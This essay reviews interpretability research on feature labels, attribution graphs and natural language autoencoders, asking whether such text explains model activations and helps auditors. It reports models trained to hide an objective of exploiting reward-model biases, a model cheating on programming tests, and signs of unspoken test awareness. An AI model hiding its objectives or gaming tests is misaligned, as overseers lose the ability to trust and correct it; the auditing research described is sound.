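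In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group feeds the "Texas" group, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from Dallas to Austin, skipping the state. The label "say Austin" describes an effect, so the people who wrote these labels were already describing more than inputs.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in Claude itself, using labels and groups they had already settled. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the activity of "Texas" fell but "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that were not capitals. Both results are what someone would predict from the labels and the arrows between them.

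To find features for the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and took the features that played the same role, rather than searching the labels for "California". They could have identified the features by index number alone, and Claude would still have answered "Sacramento". Predicting that answer did not strictly require the label either, because Claude had already given it in response to the Oakland prompt.

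The labels helped at other stages. To group the Texas features, someone had to notice that they all concerned Texas, and thinking of Texas as a state led to Oakland as a source of counterparts. The labels also help explain another result. When Lindsey and colleagues substituted features for places that are not US states, they had to activate them more strongly to change the answer. We would expect this if this step normally represents a state, but index numbers alone would give us no reason to expect it. The intervention established that the features cause the answer, and the labels connected them to facts about geography that people already know.

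The labels would have been little use without the graph, because someone who knew only that the "Texas" and "say Austin" features were active could not have told whether Claude went through Texas, took the shortcut, or did both. Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels "very rough interpretations" and say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

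They also traced how Claude completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and suppressing them there changed that line's last word. The researchers could also change the ending by activating a "green" feature from another poem, but only if they did so at the line break. In ordinary text, that feature fires on the word "green" in many contexts, so the label is correct, but it omits the feature's role in helping to choose the next rhyme at the end of a line of verse.

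## Does text that can rebuild an activation explain it?

A label describes one feature, but many features are active on every token, so a reader would have to combine all their labels to find out what the model represents there. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole activation instead. One model writes a few short paragraphs about the activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The text scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. A text with a high score must contain a good deal of information about the activation, but people disagree about whether the text also explains the activation.

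### Two copies of the model

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They make both parts from the model they want to study. The first part, the verbaliser, is a full copy of that model. They prompt it to write four or five snippets of text describing a vector, and include a placeholder token in the prompt. A language model normally starts by turning each token into a list of numbers. For the placeholder, they replace that list with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then writes its text as usual.

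The second part, the reconstructor, is a copy that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads the text, and a simple learned formula turns the reconstructor's activation on the last token into an estimate of the original. The researchers scale all activations to length one, so only the estimate's direction matters.

Two unmodified copies of the model don't work, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers cut passages off at random points and ask Claude which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 stops in the middle of the word "Joseon", and Claude's summary notes that the name needs completing and that the passage reads like a formal chronicle. The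 verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. Claude sees only the passage, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The basic reward for a text is

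$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructor's guess. The reconstructor trains on the same texts, so both parts improve together. Nothing in this reward favours readable English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To keep the text readable, the researchers also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the word choices it learned in the warm start.

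They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, the obvious guess without the text. If that guess has an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

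### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Anthropic's earlier work found that Claude plans the rhyme of a couplet before writing the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same first line, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The NLA text for the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although the prompt did not. Claude then ended the second line with "rabbit".

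The researchers edited the NLA text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two rebuilt activations, $\Delta$. They then changed Claude's own activation at the line break to

$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude stopped writing "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text did nothing in Opus 4.6. It did work consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning.

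This edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan. A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text for one token of the formula and steered with the difference. This made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. But the result depends on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and it apparently can't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

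### Informative but full of inventions

The NLA text about the rabbit also refers to a "Foolish poetry!" header and a request to fix a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. To measure how common such errors are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model split NLA texts into claims and check each one against the passage. The passage supported about 64% of the claims about themes, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about specific details. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For instance, a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that also appeared in the texts for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading NLA texts for their themes.

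They also deleted claims one at a time and rebuilt the activation. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it should gradually fall if true claims help more.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. For example, one passage gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA text for it contains the names Kristopher Ellis,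 Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look a little like "Grizzell", so they may have helped the reconstructor even though they are wrong.

The same texts are highly informative. Given only the NLA text, another model picked the passage's real continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also tested whether the texts carry more than the general topic. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share a topic but give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" After the warm start, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right passage's text as with the text for a similar passage. A few hundred training steps later, it was about three to eleven times as probable, so training made the texts more informative even as they became less accurate.

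A claim that the passage doesn't support may still be true of the activation. A judge who checked the rabbit text against the prompt would mark "rabbit" as unsupported, even though Claude was about to write it. The three wrong names are harder to defend this way.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims the reconstruction depends on by changing each specific claim to a false alternative and measuring whether the rebuilt activation got worse. In the released NLA for the small model Qwen2.5 7B, it clearly got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In one check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the text and failed when he masked the content words, which suggests it relies mainly on the text's gist.

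### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these problems come from the test itself. To rebuild an activation, a text has to identify it but doesn't have to accurately describe what it does. Suppose an NLA text contains two claims about a state: that it responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that it is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. Deleting the second would then leave the reconstruction just as accurate. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would worsen the reconstruction only as much as the new words happened to move the rebuilt activation. Steering could distinguish the three versions, because they predict different changes in behaviour.

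Their other example comes from the experiment in which Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, though in Frege's terms they have different senses. Šekrst and Geld say the first phrase shows how the model reached its answer, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while the second only names the state. But if a reconstructor recovers only Texas from each phrase, both get the same score, so the score can't identify the better explanation.

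The conclusion follows, but the example is weaker than it looks. The phrase "the state where Dallas is" describes Texas, not a computation. A reader who takes it as an account of Claude's reasoning is inferring the steps from the question. Claude also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, and the phrase doesn't show whether Claude used it.

Real reconstructors also recover more than Texas, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. The activation probably contains traces of Dallas too, so the phrase that mentions Dallas, which they consider more explanatory, would probably score higher. But it would do so because it mentions Dallas, not because it explains more. "A state that the model chose without considering Dallas" also mentions Dallas, and might score nearly as well.

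Dingeto provides better evidence for their argument. He trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relies on. For example, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". A separately trained reconstructor could use the true claims but got little from the codes.

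Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes did little harm to reconstruction, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a text that mentions a mirror still mentions one after translation, so the test could miss a code like the one in my example. Nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs contain such codes.

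Lek and colleagues show that the reward can also ignore true information that helps identify an activation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a text correctly says that it points right or left. The text has ruled out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single guess $u$ of length one, and its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mu \cdot u$$

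where $\mu$ is the average of the remaining possibilities. Right and left average to zero, so the error is 2 whatever the guess, just as it would be without the text. Lek and colleagues propose a variant, Flow-NLA, that gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the text to remove the noise. Knowing that the answer is right or left then helps. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information, with fewer writing faults and a smaller rise in unsupported claims.

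### What the successful edits show

Editing an NLA text changes Claude's behaviour in the way the new words suggest, which may seem surprising if the texts only identify activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that a new word points the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The edit shows that the word picks out a state. Steering shows what that state does, but the reconstruction score does not, because a misleading word for the same region would have scored just as well.

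They are right about the score, but at least some words in NLA texts do more than an index number can. Changing a feature's index number from 14949 to 14950 leads to an unrelated feature, and nobody could predict the effect from the numbers. By contrast, the researchers chose "penalty" for its English meaning, and Claude's answers changed in the direction that meaning suggested.

A single statement can both identify a state and describe its role. For example, "The line will end with 'rabbit'" helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation and also predicts what Claude will write. NLA texts should contain many statements like this, because the warm-start summaries describe what a model would use to predict the next words.

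Still, a successful edit doesn't prove that the original text was right. The reconstructor is a language model, so it may turn "even numbers are penalized" into a suitable vector regardless of what Claude's activation contained. Steering with that vector would then be much like adding the sentence to the prompt, as Šekrst and Geld also suggest. One could test this by making the same edit to the NLA text for an unrelated prompt and steering with the result. If that worked equally well, the original experiment would show that the reconstructor can produce effective activations from text, but not that the verbaliser had described this activation correctly.

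Šekrst and Geld suggest making such edits a routine check. Researchers would change one clause at a time and rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation stayed the same, they would mark the clause as unverified. If it changed, they would steer the model with the difference and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts. Going by Dingeto's results for Qwen, most specific claims would be marked as unverified.

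### What training removes

If Šekrst and Geld are right, reinforcement learning should remove statements that don't help identify an activation, whether or not they are true. An experiment on Qwen2.5 7B supports this. The experimenters added one sentence to every summary used for the warm start: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to end every text with it. The sentence disappeared completely fewer than 100 steps into reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run.

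A sentence that appears in every text can't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another, and it takes up space in a text limited to 150 tokens. Training would probably have removed "This activation comes from a language model" too, although it is true. The loss of the sentence about Carthage therefore doesn't show that training corrects falsehoods, even though Qwen presumably has no views on Carthage. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of texts within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200.

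The third version used false statements that varied with the passage. Claude wrote summaries that were related to each passage but untrue, and this time training hardly corrected them:

| Warm start | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after | FVE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. The ordinary NLA's text also became less truthful during training. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that a text is true, at least for this small model.

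Even when asked to make everything up, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, so the false summaries contained some truth. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes how the passage ends, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may be enough for most of the reconstruction, even if the rest of the text is wrong.

### Suspicions and hidden motives

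Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators and other readers will treat the texts that NLAs produce as testimony about why a model acted as it did. They also point out that these texts are hardest to check independently when people most want to use them, such as to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested.

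Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether this suspicion appeared in NLA texts when they would expect it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA texts indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned it. More realistic prompts tended to lower this percentage. So something in Claude's activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be a representation of artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

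NLAs did well in an audit where the researchers already knew the model's hidden motive. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Documents about a fictional study had taught it that the systems grading its answers had biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditing programs with an NLA could identify this motive without access to the training data. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

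The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fictional study. When it received an activation about chocolate, it might have supplied the motive from those weights rather than from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a similar doubt about earlier methods, because it found that models could pass some of the tests used to evaluate them with the original input alone, without the activations. Where the verbaliser got the motive matters less for the audit, since the motive was in the audited model either way, than for finding out whether the motive influenced a particular answer.

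Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether NLA texts help explain particular answers. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 answers when its inputs were called "max" and "min", but only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, and NLA texts didn't improve its predictions. The texts almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the cases where the change did affect behaviour, only 0.6% had texts stating that one caused the other.

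### Labels written from a feature's direction

A model can also learn to describe a single feature from its vector. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the directions of SAE features in place of a word and trained it to write Neuronpedia's labels for them. The training used no reconstructor. On new features, a judge model rated the similarity of its labels to Neuronpedia's at 76 out of 100, compared with 59 for copying the label of the most similar feature in the training set. The new labels had an average simulation score of 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 of Neuronpedia's own. A model can do better than the labels it learned from if their errors are partly random, because it learns the general pattern rather than each mistake.

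After similar training, Llama 3.1 also described its own features better than Qwen3 8B described them. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, meaning that a model is better placed than others to explain itself. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, described Llama 3.1's features about as well as Llama 3.1 did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 64 to 74 out of 100 when the researchers first trained a converter between the two models' activations. The advantage may therefore come mostly from having similar activations, as Li and colleagues suggest.

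SAEVerbalizer, the system that produced the label "forever" for feature 14949, works in a similar way. Meng and colleagues add a feature's direction to a model's activations and train only the later layers to write the label. The best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% before training. Agreement is an imperfect measure because a label that differs from Neuronpedia's may be better, as "forever" seems to be.

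When Meng and colleagues added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and for coffee at once, the system produced "love of coffee". Reversing the direction for "lessons learned" gave "lesson plan". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the system has learned something general about how directions relate to meanings and isn't just recalling labels.

Neither system uses activating examples when it writes a label, but both were trained on labels based on such examples. At best, they predict what a labelling model would have written after reading the examples. A feature's direction contains information about its effect on the output, but this training does little to reward labels that describe that effect.

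Labels can also come from NLA texts. One small test used 40 random features from Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, the experimenter took the five examples that activated it most strongly, generated NLA texts for the activations where the feature peaked, and had Claude write a label from those texts. These labels did about as well in detection and fuzzing as labels Claude wrote from the examples themselves, but both kinds scored close to chance.

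The features may have caused this result. One had three top examples about selling things on the website Redbubble, but its weaker examples included a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit. No short label would fit all these examples. Meng and colleagues checked random features by hand in another layer of the same model, and most of those had no coherent pattern either. A better test would compare the two kinds of label on features that people can describe.

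## Do labels help people and auditing programs do a job?

An incomplete label could still be useful if it helps someone complete a task. But a project that uses labelled features may succeed without any help from the labels. The features alone may have been enough, in which case their index numbers would have served just as well, or someone may have learned what they needed from the activating examples. A label helped only if someone acted on its words and would have done worse without them.

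### Removing gender from a classifier

One practical success comes from the same project as the 101 "plural nouns" features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of the small model Pythia 70M. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They wanted it to rely on profession instead, without training it on biographies of female professors or male nurses.

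They first found the 67 features that most affected the classifier's accuracy. For each one, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

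| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed after inspection | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using the balanced test data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

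A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the gender column. The groups in the last column are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. After inspection and retraining, the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. Inspection also did at least as well as the method in the fourth row, which had an unfair advantage because the researchers used the balanced biographies to find the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy.

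They tried to inspect neurons the same way but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. So it mattered that people could understand the features' examples.

The judges did not need labels for any of this, because they had examples and effects and only had to decide yes or no for each feature. A label like "female-associated words" might have been enough for many features, but the researchers did not test whether someone with only labels would have removed the same 55. A label written from activating examples would also have left out the features' effects, which the judges could see.

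The judges were the researchers, who had assembled the biographies and knew that gender was the problem. Someone who had to discover the classifier's problem might have made different choices.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams look for concerning behaviour in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's hidden objective was to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. It had learned about 52 of these biases from made-up documents, including the one about chocolate in recipes. Auditing programs later found the same kind of objective with an NLA.

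Three teams received training data in which one document in 10,000 was about the biases. Finding these documents was the key step, because they revealed the motive and the list of biases.

| Team | Could use SAEs | Had training data | Researcher-hours to the key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | No | No | Over 70, without success |

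Team 1's success came from one researcher, who ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features most active on the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one about reward model biases, and its strongest training examples included the made-up documents.

The advantage of SAEs is smaller than it looks in the table. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs, but on the first morning one member in New York found the documents before most of the team, in California, had woken up. The organisers then put that person and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1, and the rest became Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore the best result from a larger group.

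Marks and colleagues later found that they had not needed the SAE. They used a small embedding model, with no access to Claude, to rank the training documents by similarity to Team 1's sentence. One of the made-up documents came 20th, so an auditor reading down the list could have reached it in a few minutes.

The SAE did better than text search when the starting point didn't resemble the documents. If an auditor started from a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, text search failed to find the documents, but the features active in that conversation led to them. Over 100 ordinary questions, 83 of the SAE's million features were active more than 90% of the time on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and two of those 83 were about reward model biases. Text search can't link that token to the biases, because the token has no topic.

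In these cases, the feature connected the behaviour to the documents, and the auditors learned what was going on by reading the documents. Labels could have saved time, since a person can read 200 labels much faster than 200 sets of examples. But even an accurate label could have misled someone who wanted to steer the model. For some biases, amplifying a feature about reward model biases made the biased text less likely, and the researchers don't yet know why.

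The exercise had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so it can't establish how much SAEs help. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more blind audits.

### An auditing agent that gets only labels

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. When the agent could only chat with the version it was investigating, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

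The researchers then gave the agent extra tools. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and collected the 50 most active features on each token, with labels from the company Goodfire. Claude Haiku removed features whose labels were about grammar or other low-level patterns, and dropped tokens whose remaining labels had no common theme. The agent received the rest and had to work from the labels, because it had no tool for looking up activating examples.

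The SAE tool helped little with any type of model. The best tool had another language model write many openings for the audited model to continue, and it used no information from inside the audited model. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with this tool.

Labels did help in one case, where a version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model's answers revealed the bias. The labels worked well as an index here, because they helped the agent find the right topic to ask about. However, the researchers chose this case as a highlight, so luck may account for part of the improvement. Three other tools did better than the SAE tool on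 it, with 14 or 15 successes.

In another case, the labels were relevant but the agent couldn't use them. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. One of the labels was "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who already knows about the cheating can see the connection, but the agent missed it and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to check whether evidence fits a behaviour than to think of the behaviour.

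The label also named only the subject matter and gave no sign that the model cheats. An honest model would probably activate the same feature on the same problems. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind today's best models, might have tested more possibilities, but it would have had to suspect cheating without any hint from the label.

### Discovering concepts or acting on them

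By the middle of 2025, SAEs had done badly in several large comparisons. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A simple classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the model's own activations. Wu and colleagues, who made the steering benchmark AxBench, tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than an SAE at detecting a concept in a text. Prompting and extra training were better than an SAE at getting a model to write about a concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to results like these by giving SAE research a lower priority.

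Peng and colleagues argue that in all of these tasks, someone names the concept in advance. There are many good ways to detect or promote a known concept. An SAE has no advantage at detection because its features only approximate the original activation and lose some of its information. Prompting works well for steering because companies train language models to follow instructions. But these methods are much less useful when nobody knows which concept matters. A researcher then needs a list of candidates, which a labelled dictionary provides.

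The position paper's main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes people click on news headlines. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, so the label "protests or actions of dissent" becomes the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract more clicks. The method produced more hypotheses with statistically significant support than topic models, word counts or simply prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The same five people developed the method and wrote the position paper.

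Here the label itself does the job, because it is the product, but its success is little evidence that it explains the feature. To test the hypothesis, the researcher finds the headlines about protests and compares their clicks with those of other headlines, without using the feature. If the feature fired only on headlines about street marches, "protests" would be too broad a label, but the hypothesis about protests could still be true.

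These features also describe the headlines, not how a chatbot works. The same is true when researchers use features to compare collections of documents, as Jiang and colleagues did with film descriptions. Researchers used a related method to compare two versions of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at predicting old spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

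Peng and colleagues point out that bad labels do less harm when researchers use them to suggest hypotheses, because a hypothesis based on a bad label fails its test. In detection or steering, an unreliable feature directly harms the result. This is a good argument for using labels to find ideas, as long as someone tests them. Testing doesn't help with concepts that the dictionary lacks or its labels omit, because the researcher wouldn't think to test those.

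The line between discovering and acting is less clear in practice. To remove gender from the classifier, the researchers first went through features to find the unwanted ones, then acted on what they found. AuditBench is a pure discovery task, but the SAE tool helped little there. SAEs may be better suited to discovery than to other tasks and still be no better at it than the alternatives.

Newer results have also narrowed the gap in steering. Arad and colleagues found that choosing features by their effect on the output makes SAEs considerably better at steering, though they still fall well short of prompting. The results for detection are mixed.

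### Useful features with unhelpful labels

One of the better results for detection comes from *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that grade other models' writing. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B scored 1,600 news summaries that experts had already rated. The models scored them for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the researchers recorded which SAE features were active just before each score.

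For each model and criterion, the team selected the 42 to 87 features that fired disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated well, or on those rated badly. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from these features. The measure of agreement is 1 if the ratings match perfectly, about 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they disagree systematically.

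The classifier agreed with the experts better than the model's own scores did in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion. The largest difference was for Gemma on fluency, where the model's own scores had an agreement of −0.42 with the experts and the classifier reached 0.56. Some of this gain came from training on expert ratings, since a classifier trained only on Gemma's probabilities for the five possible scores reached 0.38.

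In seven of the eight combinations, the selected features also did slightly better than the full activation, which has more than 5,000 numbers. Only one of those differences was larger than two standard deviations, so the selected features and the full activation are best treated as equal. The selection may matter more than the SAE, because the SAE features never did better than the full activation without it, and Haldar and colleagues didn't try the same selection on the numbers in the full activation. Still, matching the full activation with a few dozen features is better than one would expect from the 2025 results.

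The labels were another matter. The team looked up Gemma's selected features on Neuronpedia. There were 140 in all, since some served several criteria:

| What the label describes | Features |
|---|---|
| Numbers or quantities | 36 |
| Code or markup | 21 |
| Greetings and conversational openers | 6 |
| Other topics with no evident relation to judging text | 50 |
| No label | 27 |

A few labels seemed relevant, such as "writing style, tone, and polish" and "errors and mistakes". But a reader would not guess from "python code" or "numbers and currency" that a feature helps separate good summaries from bad ones. An auditor who searched the labels for "fluency" or "coherence" would have missed nearly all of these features.

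The labels may still be right about ordinary text, because a small language model wrote them from examples in a general web corpus, which probably contains little summary grading. The features about numbers also make some sense, because the model grading the summaries was about to write a number from 1 to 5. Some may reflect the score it was about to give rather than its assessment of the summary. Haldar and colleagues also warn that their evidence is only correlational, so the features may predict the experts' ratings without influencing the model's scores. The features did this job without any help from their labels.

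In other work, the labels are the reason for using an SAE. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor built at the bank Barclays for AI agents, models that can take actions such as looking up a share price or sending a message. Before each step, the monitor predicts from SAE features whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the next action is. It correctly predicted whether a tool was needed 75% of the time with GPT-OSS 20B and 71% with Gemma 3 27B. Classifiers that used the raw activations did better on the same data, but neither kind was consistently better on a different benchmark.

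Tatsat and Shater keep the SAE because a reviewer can see which named features led to a warning. They rate the monitor's audit value as high and a raw classifier's as medium. These ratings are their own judgement and don't come from a test with auditors.

The labels vary in usefulness. Some of the top features for risk are about passwords and logging in, which makes sense because the team's definition of a risky action includes authentication. But the top features for needing a tool have labels such as "legal and formal language", "coordinates, measurements" and "high-freq common words, punctuation". A reviewer who read that an agent needed a tool because of common words and punctuation would have a name for the cause but no better idea of whether to believe the warning. The experiments on explanatory names suggest that some reviewers would still feel better informed.

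### What user studies have measured

Companies and researchers build interfaces for exploring features, hoping to help people understand models better. Li and colleagues tested their interface, *ConceptViz*, with 12 computer science students who had all done some research on language models. After 20 minutes of training, each student spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. They then completed a questionnaire and an interview.

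The students rated the tool highly, with averages from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 across the ten questions. They agreed that it was easy to use, that they would use it again, and that it helped them understand what features mean. But the study didn't test that understanding by scoring whether they had found a good feature for negative emotions or could predict when it would fire. It also had no comparison group using a simpler tool, or the same tool without labels.

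A case from the same paper shows why feeling informed isn't enough. An expert using *ConceptViz* found a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool plots each activating example by how strongly it activates the feature and how close its text is to the label. One example with high activation but little similarity to the label used "plant" to mean a factory. The expert concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word, although amplifying it in a story about a garden did produce more vegetation. The expert found the feature through its label but needed the example to correct that label. One student also singled out seeing this kind of mismatch as a valuable part of the tool.

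The small test of SAEExplainer's labels comes closer to measuring understanding. Its annotators had to choose which of two similar texts activated a feature, so their answers could be wrong. But they didn't then use what they had learned to do another task.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

The direct test of what labels contribute is to keep the features, shuffle or remove their labels, and see whether people or programs do the job worse. No published study seems to have done this for a practical task. Chen shuffled labels, but only to test whether they predict when features fire.

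Researchers routinely run the equivalent control for features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, for example, removing nine selected features lowered a model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average. The comparison shows that the selected features mattered in particular. Without a similar comparison for labels, it's hard to say how much of any success is due to the words.

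AuditBench would suit this experiment because its models and agent are public. One group of runs could get the correct labels, another the labels of random other features, a third the activating examples without labels, and a fourth both the correct labels and the examples. With 16 runs on each of the 56 models, every group would have 896 runs, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points. The labels would have to be shuffled after the step that drops tokens whose labels have no common theme, since shuffled labels would rarely have one.

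The groups should also have the same limit on how much the agent can read. A label is a few words long, while one feature's examples run to several hundred, so an agent could scan dozens of labels in the same space. If labels help with auditing, their brevity may well be the main reason.

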